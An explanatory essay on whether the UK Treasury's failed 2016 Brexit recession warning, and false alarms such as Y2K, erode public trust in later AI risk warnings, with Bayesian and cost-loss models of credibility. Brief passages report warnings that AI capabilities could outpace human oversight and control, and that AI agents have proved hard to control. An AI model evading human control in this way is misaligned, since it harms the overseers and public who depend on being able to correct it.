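# How failed official economic warnings affect public trust in later AI risk warnings

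## What a failed warning is and how it could cost trust

Finance ministries, central banks and other public bodies warn of possible harm, and some of their warnings turn out wrong. People who remember these failures may give less weight to later warnings, even from a different body about a different danger. Governments and companies now warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and earlier failed warnings, especially economic ones, may already have made the public less willing to listen.

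Two British episodes show the problem. On 23 May 2016, a month before the referendum on leaving the European Union, Prime Minister David Cameron and his finance minister, George Osborne, presented an analysis by the Treasury, Osborne's ministry. They warned in the UK government's *Britain to enter recession with 500,000 UK jobs lost* that a vote to leave would bring a year-long recession. The country voted to leave, but no recession followed. Growth slowed gradually and employment rose, according to *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018) by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. On 30 November 2026 a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the UK body that tests advanced AI models. Its directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's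 ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

People who remember the failed 2016 warning may have a reason to discount the 2026 letter, because the Treasury and the institute belong to the same state and a prime minister presented both warnings. But the two bodies use different methods and study different subjects, and an economist's mistake about a recession is poor evidence about whether people can control an AI system. Whether the public draws that distinction is an empirical question.

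### Warnings, forecasts and scenarios

A warning is a public statement that something harmful may happen, meant to change what people or governments do. A forecast is a prediction, and a forecaster can make one without wanting anybody to act on it. Many official forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if stated assumptions hold, for example about policy or interest rates. A scenario is a detailed description of a possible future that is not presented as the most likely one.

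The 2016 announcement mixed all four. Treasury economists modelled two scenarios, a "shock" and a "severe shock", which differed in the trade terms Britain would get after leaving. Output after two years was 3.6% lower in the first and 6% lower in the second. These figures, like the job losses, were relative to what the Treasury expected after a vote to remain, so output could end up 3.6% "lower" without shrinking by nearly that much. Ministers nonetheless put the recession in the headline, and Osborne spoke of a "DIY recession". Once the country had voted to leave, the most visible condition was met, and most people were left to check a flat prediction that Britain would enter a recession.

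The caveats were still justified. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, pointed out in *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* (2017) that leaving the EU had no precedent and that its effect depended on future policy and on negotiations that had not yet started. Any estimate was therefore highly uncertain. A listener who understood this would have had less reason to blame the forecasters later.

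A source can lose both trust and credibility after a failed warning. Trust is the belief that a source is competent and honest, and it is usually measured by a survey question. Credibility is how far people move their own beliefs towards what the source says. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of a recession is 10%, her finance ministry says it is 70%, and she raises her estimate to 40%. She has moved 30 of the 60 points between her view and the ministry's, so the ministry's credibility with her is one half. If a failed forecast makes her move only 15 points the next time she faces the same gap, its credibility has fallen to a quarter.

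People who trust an institution often find its warnings credible, but not always. A voter can think Treasury economists are honest and able but believe that nobody can predict recessions, so a new forecast hardly moves him. Another voter can distrust the government on nearly everything and still leave the house when officials say the river is rising. A poll about trust would wrongly predict how both respond to warnings. Polls are the cheapest evidence to collect, but they can miss the practical damage from a failed warning, which comes through lost credibility.

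### Five kinds of failure

Warnings and events can come apart in five ways.

- A false alarm is a warning after which the harm did not come, such as the recession the Treasury expected after a vote to leave.
- A missed event is a harm that came without a warning. The banking crisis of 2008 took most official forecasters by surprise.
- In a warning of exaggerated size, the harm comes but is smaller than predicted. The average forecast of growth from 2015 to 2018 dropped from 6.5% before the referendum to 4.4% after it, and the economy grew by 4.9%, so forecasters overstated the loss by roughly a third.
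- Wrong timing means that the harm comes earlier or later than predicted. The same forecasters expected a sharp fall in growth in 2017 and a rebound in 2018, and got a slower, longer decline.
- An averted event is a harm that did not come because people acted on the warning. The usual example is the year 2000 computer bug.

The referendum examples show that one episode can fit several of these categories at once. People who remember the headline about a recession will count the economists' warnings as a false alarm, while people who look up growth over three years will find that the forecasts were right in direction but somewhat too pessimistic. Both groups are correct about the part they checked, but more people saw the headline.

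An official can avoid false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but will then miss more events. A record without false alarms therefore doesn't prove skill, because the official may just be waiting until the harm is obvious.

An averted disaster is a success, but from outside it looks the same as a false alarm because officials warn, people spend money, and little happens. Before 2000, many computer systems left the century out of dates, so programs could mistake the new year for 1900, as Thomas (2017) explained in a lecture. The United States alone spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, and 1 January 2000 brought only minor trouble. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its *Y2K Aftermath* "Crisis Averted". The economist John Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that programmers in large organisations had lived through a huge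 and successful repair job, but the general public saw one more panic and false alarm. Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke*, attributed that impression to the people who had taken the bug seriously.

To tell the two apart, one would have to know what would have happened without the repairs, and nobody saw that. The next best thing is to compare those who prepared with those who did not. Sceptics pointed out that South Korea and Russia had done little and come through well. But according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, suppliers sent their software patches all over the world, so the work of those who prepared also protected those who had not. If that is right, the comparison is much weaker evidence than it seems. Some failures also went unreported. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad had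 been too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News's *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

None of this proves that the money was well spent. Quiggin, who had predicted few critical problems anywhere, complained that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the threat or the cost of the alternatives. Small businesses and schools that waited for faults to appear and then fixed them did not collapse. The repairs probably prevented serious failures in some large systems and achieved very little elsewhere. But the people best placed to say so had done the work themselves, and people came to suspect that programmers had exaggerated the danger to get paid. Anyone who warns of a danger and also sells the remedy is open to the same suspicion.

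### Three questions about lost trust

The simplest question is whether a failed warning lowers trust in the source that gave it. Researchers call it a cry-wolf effect when a source's false alarms reduce the response to its later warnings. Experiments can test for this directly. The researcher decides whether the source turns out right or wrong, then measures how far participants move towards its next statement. Weather services issue warnings often, and some districts get more false alarms than others, so researchers can also compare how people in each respond. Polls cover much longer periods and real institutions, but they are weak evidence of cause. If trust in a treasury falls in the year after a bad forecast, other things the government did that year could also have contributed.

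Carry-over is a change in trust in one source or subject caused by the failure of another. It can occur between sources, between subjects, or both at once. If a treasury's failed recession forecast affected trust in an AI institute's letter, for example, both the source and the subject would differ. The Bank of England is a cleaner case because only the subject changed. Ministers cited its warnings in May 2016 in support of the Treasury's, and in November 2026 its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps.

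To show that a failed economic warning reduces trust in later AI warnings, a study would need to tell only one of two comparable groups about the failure, then measure how both respond to a warning about AI. No known study has done this. The existing evidence is indirect and covers either how distrust spreads between institutions in general or how people who distrust officials feel about AI. A correlation between distrust of officials and attitudes to AI is easy to overread, because a person might have distrusted both treasuries and AI institutes for another reason, such as a dislike of government, even if every forecast had come true.

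The wording of a warning may also affect how much trust is lost when it fails. Cameron told the public what a vote to leave "would" do, while the institute's directors wrote "could" and attached their uncertainty to the claim itself. The second style seems likely to lose less trust if the harm never arrives, and an experiment can test this. Researchers give different groups the same prediction as a single number, a range or a probability, then tell everyone how things turned out, and only then measure trust and credibility. A study that stops before the outcome measures how people react to a hedge, which is weak evidence of how much the hedge protects trust after a failed prediction. But a warning so cautious that no event could contradict it may protect its author's reputation without changing anyone's behaviour.

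### Who warns about AI

Governments, AI companies and their staff, safety institutes and academics all issue warnings about AI risk, and each is in a different position from a treasury issuing an economic warning.

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors of an institute inside a government department, so a citizen who distrusts the government has a reason to distrust them too. They also have weaker access to evidence than a treasury, which can draw on the state's own tax and employment figures. An institute needs companies to hand over their models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the press had reported before the letter that Anthropic, a leading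 AI developer, had withheld its latest model from the British institute. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that the same company had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published.

Companies and their employees know the technology best, but they also have a stake in selling it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. People could find this more believable because it seems to go against his employer's interest, or they could take it as a boast about how powerful the product is or a bid for rules that would hold back competitors. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, wanted Anthropic's warning taken seriously, but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories. The Treasury's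 ministers also had a stake in the outcome in 2016, when they were campaigning for one side of the vote. Academics usually have less at stake, although AI companies fund some of them and hire others.

A larger difference is precedent. Treasuries have many past recessions to learn from, and outsiders can check a forecaster's calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Most warnings about advanced AI concern events that have never occurred, so no such record exists. The difference is smaller for the Treasury's 2016 forecast, which also concerned something unprecedented. Its failure is therefore a somewhat better guide to AI warnings than the failure of most recession forecasts would be.

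The Treasury's warning covered two years, and anyone could check it. Hubinger's covers ten. *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, in City AM, reports that he thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about a future "superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people. If 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, he will not have been wrong, because an estimate somewhat above 10% still means a catastrophe was unlikely, but many people will call his warning a false alarm anyway. For years to come, then, long-range AI warnings can lose credibility only for other reasons, such as failed predictions about AI in the nearer term or the failures of other institutions.

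Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a review of every department's cyber defences and promised tougher security rules for health, energy and water services. If no attack comes, officials can say that the defences worked, and the public will have as little way to check this as it had in January 2000.

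## How much trust one failed warning should cost in theory

Even a reliable source sometimes gives a false alarm, so one failed warning can't settle whether the source deserves trust. How much the failure should count against the source depends on how much more often an unreliable source would make the same mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate this effect.

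### Bayes' rule applied to a warning

Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be sound or alarmist. The source states a 10% risk of some harm. When sound sources say this, the harm follows 10% of the time, and when alarmist sources say it, the harm follows 1% of the time. Then nothing happens. To find her new belief that the source is sound, the listener takes the chance that the source is sound and nothing happens, and divides it by the chance that nothing happens at all:

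$$P(S \mid N) = \frac{P(S)\,P(N \mid S)}{P(S)\,P(N \mid S) + P(A)\,P(N \mid A)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.476$$

Suppose someone thinks a source is equally likely to be sound or alarmist. If it warns of a 10% risk and nothing happens, their belief that it is sound falls from 50% to about 48%. The drop is small because even when a sound source warns of a 10% risk, nothing happens nine times in ten.

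Repeated false alarms do lower trust. Each further independent warning without an event multiplies the odds (the chance that the source is sound divided by the chance that it is alarmist) by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. After ten such warnings, the odds have fallen from 1 to 0.39, which means about a 28% chance that the source is sound. This justifies doubt but not dismissal, because a sound source would issue ten such warnings without an event about 35% of the time. A single event would then multiply the odds by ten and raise that 28% chance to 79%.

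Now suppose the source says that the harm "will" happen, and that sound sources are right 90% of the time when they say this and alarmists 30%. A miss is then seven times as likely from an alarmist, so one miss cuts the listener's belief that the source is sound from 50% to 12.5%. About twenty false alarms that each gave a 10% chance of harm would do the same damage.

The last column of the table shows how likely she should consider the harm the next time the source issues the same warning. Whether she acts depends on this probability.

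| Warning | What happened | Belief that the source is sound | Chance of harm after the next such warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10% risk" | No test yet | 50% | 5.5% |
| "10% risk" | One false alarm | 48% | 5.3% |
| "10% risk" | Ten false alarms | 28% | 3.5% |
| "10% risk" | One event | 91% | 9.2% |
| "Will happen" | No test yet | 50% | 60% |
| "Will happen" | One false alarm | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| "Will happen" | One event | 75% | 75% |

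The 12.5% depends heavily on how accurate the listener expects sound forecasters to be. If even they are right only 60% of the time when they say "will" about something unprecedented, a miss leaves her belief at 36%. If she thinks sound and alarmist forecasters do equally badly, she learns nothing from a miss about which kind she is listening to. For this reason, the voter who thinks nobody can predict recessions had no reason to act on the Treasury's 2016 forecast or to trust the Treasury less after it failed.

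The blogger Scott Alexander works through similar cases in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten. Some people feared that each new type of weapon the United States sent to Ukraine might lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose one theory puts that chance at 2% for each new type, a rival theory puts it at zero, and both start out equally likely. Three deliveries without a nuclear strike should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Someone who had put the chance at 90% each time should lose nearly all her credibility after the same three deliveries.

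Alexander also discusses dangers that grow. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, and dies at 1,000 mg. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety warnings make the same mistake when they count each harmless larger model as a refutation. A safe small dose is indeed weak evidence about a large one. But anyone can claim after the fact that the danger lies at the next step up, so this defence is only convincing from people who gave low odds for the earlier steps at the time. Alexander accepts a version of this limit, since he does not defend a pundit who predicts a dictatorship at every election, where the risk has no reason to rise each time.

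The figure for ten false alarms also holds only if each alarm is a separate test. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is one prediction, however often he repeats it. If his figure is exactly 10%, spread evenly over the decade, and alarmists' warnings of this kind come true 1% of the time, a quiet first year should lower the listener's belief in him from 50% to 49.8%.

### When a warning is worth giving

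Weather forecasters have a standard rule for when to warn, which they call the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss if the harm strikes people who have not acted, and p the probability of the harm. People who do nothing lose pL on average, so acting is worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%. 98% of warnings issued at that threshold are false alarms, even though the forecaster has done everything correctly.

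Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, answering the boy's cry costs them $60, while a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore have cried wolf at any probability above 10%, and the villagers should have tolerated up to 90% false alarms. They gave up at around 67%. The overall share of false alarms is usually below the maximum, because some warnings are issued at probabilities well above the threshold. If every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, a 10% threshold would produce only 45% false alarms. For rare disasters, though, high probabilities hardly ever occur, so most warnings are issued near the threshold and the share of false alarms stays close to the maximum.

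In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse reached the same result for the body's defences against danger. His calculation, which he could not at first believe, showed that when a defence uses few of the body's resources, false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real threats.

Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, answering up to 99 false alarms is worthwhile if it prevents one attack. The boy in the fable lied, but people are now accused of "crying wolf" even when they raise an honest alarm about something that turns out fine. Grace thinks this makes people afraid to mention real AI risks, because they assume they get only one chance. Someone who warns of unlikely events will usually see nothing happen, even when the warnings are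 justified. Grace admits that this could be used to excuse any number of bad warnings, so she proposes collecting long records of people's predictions and scoring them properly.

Her figure of 99 assumes that the lookout notices every wolf. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives a more general limit. A warning system beats doing nothing, on average, only if the number of warnings per event is less than the share of events it catches multiplied by L/C. When the loss is a hundred times the cost, a lookout who catches every wolf can give up to 100 warnings per attack, which matches Grace's figure. One who catches a tenth of them can give only ten. Forecasters usually get worse at spotting events as the events get rarer and more extreme, and Stephenson finds that in the limit they should warn much less often than the events occur. So Grace's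 argument is strong only for people who can tell a risky situation from a safe one.

Counting only hits can hide how much skill matters. Philip Tetlock's research team won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) drew approximate curves comparing hits with false alarms for ordinary forecasters and for the best ones, whom they call superforecasters. On these curves, a superforecaster who warns of half of all real events also warns in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster who catches the same share of events.

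Suppose these rates held for a disaster that strikes in 10 of every 1,000 months, with a loss 50 times the cost of acting.

- The superforecaster gives about 163 warnings, of which 5 come true. Acting on all of them costs 163 units and prevents losses of 250.
- The ordinary forecaster gives about 312 warnings, of which 5 come true. Acting on them costs 312 units to prevent the same 250.

About 97% of the first forecaster's warnings are false alarms, and about 98% of the second's. Both would seem nearly always wrong to the public, although only one is worth listening to. In reality, the gap between them would probably be narrower, because Tetlock and colleagues drew their curves from questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and they expect the advantage of trained forecasters to shrink for rarer events.

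This is also a problem for Grace's remedy. Someone who warns once a year of an event, and correctly puts its chance at 2%, would wait 50 years on average for the first one to happen. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics of forecasting tournaments say it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated on such risks. Tetlock's group proposes scoring people on nearer events that could be early signs of a disaster. That seems the most practical option, although it depends on the untested assumption that people who forecast near events well also forecast distant ones well.

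The cost-loss rule also doesn't justify every alarm. Someone who describes a large enough loss can push the probability threshold for acting close to zero and demand action on almost any story. Tetlock and colleagues object that this would let whoever tells the worst story about a new technology veto it. People still have to judge how likely the story is.

Governments may also care more about avoiding a catastrophic year than about reducing the average loss. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster warns on 8% of harmless days, but minimising costs in the worst months requires warning on 23% of harmless days. With the same forecasting skill, this raises the share of warnings that are false alarms from about five in six to nine in ten. A government that most fears catastrophe should therefore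 accept a higher share of false alarms than one that minimises its average loss.

### Why a forecaster might wait longer

All this assumes that people keep responding. If they don't, a forecaster may do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that more people comply when the warning threshold is higher. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the threshold, so if the forecaster warns at 10%, only 10% of people act. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when protection costs almost nothing. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

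The gain from raising the threshold depends on how common confident forecasts are, so this result does not by itself justify officials who keep quiet about AI until they are nearly sure. Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5% when events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms. Such a public only responds when forecasters are nearly certain, which they almost never are about rare events. The model also leaves out the benefit of early warnings, which give people more time to act. Paté-Cornell (1986) built a method for setting the threshold that weighs this lead time against people's memory of false alerts.

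The body that warns and the people who must act may also face different costs. Suppose a disaster would cost the state 50 times as much as precautions, but would cost a household only ten times what it spends on them. At a 5% risk, the state should want everyone to act, but the household would be sensible to refuse even if it fully trusted the warning. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, therefore calculated the best warnings separately for forecasters and for users. On rainfall data from Devon, the Met Office's automatic tool issued fewer high-level warnings than the researchers' system would have given a typical user.

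Forecasters also have private reasons to stay silent. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who may be an expert or a quack and who cares only about reputation. Experts speak only when they know the answer, so one wrong prediction exposes a quack, and trust falls to zero instead of 12.5%. Quacks sometimes guess, so an analyst who makes a prediction loses reputation until the outcome is known, while one who stays silent slowly gains it. The result requires very large rewards for being right, as in markets where a few star analysts earn most of the money. Public officials rarely get such rewards, so they have even less reason to speak early unless warning is their job.

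### Carry-over between groups of experts

A failed economic warning should lower trust in AI experts only to the extent that the listener thinks the two groups tend to be reliable or unreliable together. Lancaster University's *The Bivariate Normal Distribution* gives the standard formula for two quantities that follow bell curves and are correlated:

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \mu_Y + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x - \mu_X)$$

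When a listener lowers her estimate of economic forecasters' reliability, how far she should lower her estimate of AI experts' reliability depends on the correlation between the two and on how unsure she is of each. If the correlation is 0.2 and she is equally unsure of both, a 10-point fall for the economists justifies a 2-point fall for the AI experts. If she is twice as unsure about the AI experts, which is plausible because most people know little about them, it justifies a 4-point fall.

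The same proportion applies to the earlier example if the listener also starts with 50% trust in the AI experts. The failed flat prediction lowered her trust in its source by 37.5 points, so at a correlation of 0.2 her trust in the AI experts should fall by 7.5 points, to 42.5%. If they then state a 10% risk, she should put the danger at 4.8% instead of 5.5%. Even if she thought the two groups were always either both sound or both alarmist, she would put it at 2.1%, just above the threshold for a loss 50 times the cost.

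Several failures should lower trust more than one does, but not in proportion to their number. Suppose the reliability of any two expert groups has a correlation of 0.2, and a listener learns that economists, health officials and intelligence analysts are each 10 points less reliable than she had thought. She should then lower her estimate of AI experts' reliability by about 4.3 points, not 6 (2 for each group), because the three failures are partly overlapping evidence.

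The 0.2 is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on why the first warning failed. If Treasury economists misjudged how households would respond to the referendum, it should be close to zero. If ministers pushed officials to exaggerate, it should be much higher, because ministers could put the same pressure on any body inside government.

### Where real listeners may differ

The 48% figure applies only if the listener heard "10%". In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the villagers find no wolf and complain that the boy said there was one. A listener who hears a 10% warning as "will" should, given what she thinks was said, cut her belief to 12.5% after one false alarm and to 2% after two. This misunderstanding is likely whenever a headline drops the number, and in 2016 ministers put the recession in the headline themselves.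 *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports an experiment in which flat advice was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities.

Selective memory can do even more damage. Suppose a source gives twenty warnings, each with a 10% probability, and two of the events happen, as expected if the source is sound. A listener who remembers all twenty should be 95% sure that the source is sound. If she remembers only the 18 false alarms, she will be 15% sure.

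Precautions also affect how far trust should fall. If people act on a "will" warning and prevent half of the harm, a quiet outcome should lower trust to 39%, not 12.5%. If they prevent all of it, the outcome carries no information about the source. Listeners who don't know how much harm the precautions prevented, as after the year 2000 computer repairs, can't tell which figure applies.

Finally, people may judge a speaker's motive instead of his record. Suppose a listener thinks an honest official would issue a given warning in one month out of ten, and a manipulative one in every month of a campaign. If she starts out 50% sure that the official is honest, hearing the warning should lower that to 9%, before anyone knows whether the harm will come. Stating a careful probability would not help, because she would doubt that it was his real estimate. Some voters probably heard the Treasury's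 warning this way in May 2016. They had already discounted it when they voted, so the missing recession could lower their trust only a little further.

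## Official economic warnings that failed since 2008

The Treasury's failed warning of 2016 could have come from an honest misjudgement or from political pressure to exaggerate. There is evidence for both, including the way the economists built the forecast.

### How the Treasury arrived at a recession

HM Treasury (2016) added together three effects of a vote to leave the EU. Households and firms would spend less at once because they expected to be poorer in the long run (the transition effect). They would also put off decisions until they knew what would replace EU membership (the uncertainty effect). Investors would demand higher returns for holding British assets, so borrowing would cost more and shares and houses would lose value. The Treasury fed all three into NiGEM, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research's model of the world economy, and compared the result with the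 official forecast of March 2016, which assumed that Britain would stay.

Treasury economists had no past exit from which to estimate how much uncertainty a vote to leave the EU would cause. They built an uncertainty index from six measures, including consumer surveys and share price swings, and used over 25 years of data to estimate how the economy had responded when uncertainty rose. That estimate was based on evidence, but the size of the rise after the referendum was an assumption. In the "shock" scenario, the index rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity usually varies, and stayed there for two years. This would take it almost to its peak in the recession of the early 1990s, to a level it had exceeded only 7% of the time since 1989. In the "severe shock" scenario, it rose by one and a half standard deviations. The economists called the first assumption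 cautious because uncertainty had risen far higher in the banking crisis.

The transition effect had a different weakness. In April 2016 the Treasury estimated that leaving with a negotiated trade deal would make output 6.2% lower after 15 years than staying. The May forecast assumed that people would start to adjust to this loss straight away. But 52% of voters chose to leave, and those who expected Brexit to make them richer had no reason to cut their spending. The recession forecast therefore relied partly on the public believing the April estimate. City A.M.'s *Forget the Treasury's short-term Brexit paper*, a column by a supporter of leaving, made a similar objection the day after the May forecast came out, arguing that people who expected sensible policies after Brexit might even spend more.

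The forecast recession was tiny. In the milder scenario, output fell by 0.1% in each of four quarters and then grew by 0.2% in each of the next four. By mid-2018 the economy would have been about 0.4% larger than at the referendum, and nearly all of the "3.6%" was growth that Britain would miss. Economists usually call two successive quarters of falling output a recession. Andrew Lilico, an economist writing in The Spectator, pointed out that quarterly changes of minus 0.2%, zero, minus 0.2% and zero would have lost the same output without a recession. He added that statisticians don't measure output to the nearest 0.1%, and he attributed the recession claim to "raw politics".

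Lilico also noticed that the May report modelled only two of the three alternatives to EU membership covered in the April report. It left out the mildest, joining the European Economic Area, which would have kept Britain in the single market. Lilico thought this option might have produced no significant short-term loss. The Treasury may have had good reasons to leave it out, since prominent Leave campaigners wanted to quit the single market, but doing so removed the scenario least likely to include a recession.

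### What ministers told the public

Ministers made the Treasury's forecast sound much firmer than the economists' own text did. In the speech launching *HM Treasury analysis on the immediate economic impact of leaving the EU*, Osborne said that a vote to leave "will push our economy into a recession" and that "at least half a million jobs would be lost". The half million was the central estimate from the milder scenario, but he presented it as the minimum. He also listed job losses by region, such as 80,000 in the Midlands. The economists had not forecast each region separately. They had split the national figure among regions in proportion to employment, and had written that the true pattern would depend on which industries suffered.

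The Treasury had asked Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review its analysis. He wrote that there were "inevitably many uncertainties", including the future trading regime, and that the analysis gave reasonable estimates of the likely short-term effect. Osborne quoted the second half of that sentence, but not the first, in his foreword and his speech. The report also cited the heads of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in support, but both had said only that a vote to leave "could" bring a recession.

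The National Audit Office criticised the Treasury's presentation of its Brexit analysis a year later. It noted that the Chancellor had called the analysis "economic facts" in his forewords without mentioning uncertainty, and that the Treasury had not made the uncertainty prominent in its short-term report. The accountancy firm PwC, by contrast, had warned about the limits of its own Brexit estimates in its executive summary. Treasury officials told the auditors that their modelling "was not a forecast", because it only compared leaving with staying. That is a fair description of the method, but it is hard to reconcile with a minister telling voters that the economy will enter a recession.

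Osborne also wrote that the findings were within the range of published estimates. The auditors compared the Treasury's short-term figures with those of three other bodies and found that the Treasury's were the largest. PwC estimated a loss of 3.1% under a trade deal and the National Institute estimated 2.1%, although both estimates were for 2020 instead of mid-2018. The auditors did not judge the Treasury's assumptions, so their comparison does not show that anyone inflated them. All four studies found a loss, which suggests that independent economists also expected one and that ministers added most of the certainty.

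### What happened, and why

*How the Economics Profession Got It Wrong on Brexit* (Coutts, Gudgin and Buchanan, 2018) and the auditors recorded that the results were mixed by early 2018.

| | "Shock" | "Severe shock" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output over the first year | Four quarterly falls of 0.1% | A fall of 1.0%, then three of 0.4% | No recession |
| Unemployment | Up 520,000 | Up 820,000 | Fell |
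| Value of the pound | Down 12% | Down 15% | Down 13% after a year |
| Inflation | Up 2.3 points | Up 2.7 points | Rose as the pound fell |
| Share prices | Down 20% | Down 29% | Rose |

The scenario figures for output are growth rates from one quarter to the next, and the others are differences from what the Treasury expected after a vote to remain. Share prices rose partly because the weak pound increased the sterling value of the money that many large British companies earn abroad.

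The Treasury's defenders can point to assumptions that did not hold. Its economists assumed the government would start the formal exit process, Article 50, immediately, as Cameron had told Parliament he would. He resigned instead, and his successor waited until March 2017. They also assumed the Bank of England would leave interest rates alone. In August 2016 the Bank halved its main rate to 0.25%, offered banks cheap funding that could support £100 billion of lending, and decided to buy another £60 billion of government bonds and up to £10 billion of company bonds.

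This defence explains only part of the forecast error. The Treasury had not known which way the Bank would move, and wrote that the effect on output "could be worse under an alternative assumption". More important, the Bank's August 2016 forecast took its own measures into account and still cut expected growth for 2017 from 2.3% to 0.8%. The economy grew by about 1.8%. Unless those measures worked far better than the Bank expected, something else was wrong with the forecasts. The delay to Article 50 explains the first nine months better than the following year, when the exit talks had begun and there was still no recession.

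Coutts and colleagues, at Cambridge's Centre for Business Research and Ulster University, blamed the model's inputs. They argued that the Treasury had exaggerated the long-term loss, which made the transition effect too large, and that its figure for uncertainty was a guess. Using their own model, they estimated that uncertainty lowered consumer spending and company investment by only 0.25% in 2017, and that the weaker pound and slightly looser economic policy offset this. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Treasury economic modelling is flawed say economists* (2018), they added that the publicity had never made clear that the recession followed from an assumption. They were right about the publicity, but the Treasury did explain the assumption in the body of its report.

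Researchers who criticised the Treasury's Brexit warnings suggested that its errors came from unconscious bias, political expectations and perhaps group-think. They said that the Treasury should not have taken on what was really an academic exercise, and that its later refusal to discuss the work with outside economists was unacceptable. Most of the research team had voted to remain, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as campaigning. But the economist Simon Wren-Lewis objected on his blog, Mainly Macro (2018), that left-wing Brexit supporters relied on this single study and ignored all the others. He also thought that nobody serious still doubted that uncertainty over Brexit had harmed the economy.

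On balance, the recession forecast looks like an ordinary technical failure presented with unusual political certainty. The Bank made a similar mistake two months after the vote, when it had no campaign to help. The overstatement in the speech, the missing caveats and the choice of scenarios are more specific to the Treasury and its ministers. For a listener deciding whether to distrust officials in another field, how Osborne presented the forecast is therefore more relevant than the forecast itself.

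### Slow damage instead of a sudden shock

Economists now have nine years of data since the vote, and most estimates show a loss that built up gradually. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) estimated that by 2025 Brexit had made Britain's output 6% to 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. They compared Britain with 33 other rich countries, using five methods of averaging them, and found that its output per person had grown by 6% to 10% less than in similar countries. They also used a survey of about 7,000 British firms to compare those that had depended heavily on the EU before the vote with those that had not, and found a somewhat smaller loss.

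They attributed the slow build-up to the length of the exit. Britain formally left in January 2020 and agreed its new trade terms that December, a week before they took effect. Firms faced years of uncertainty, so they invested less, and senior managers spent time on preparations. The Treasury had written in May 2016 that talks lasting more than two years could bring "repeated and persistent rises in uncertainty". But it treated this as a risk on top of the sudden shock, which was the part ministers announced.

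The size of the loss is still disputed. The comparison with other countries has to separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic and other causes of uneven growth. In one of the five methods, the United States, whose economy grew unusually fast, makes up 61% of the comparison. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge these problems, so they added the survey of firms. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, the economist Julian Jessop called the study serious work but its estimate almost entirely wrong, although he thought it would be odd to claim that Brexit had done no harm. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, put the damage at 4%, according to China Daily (2025).

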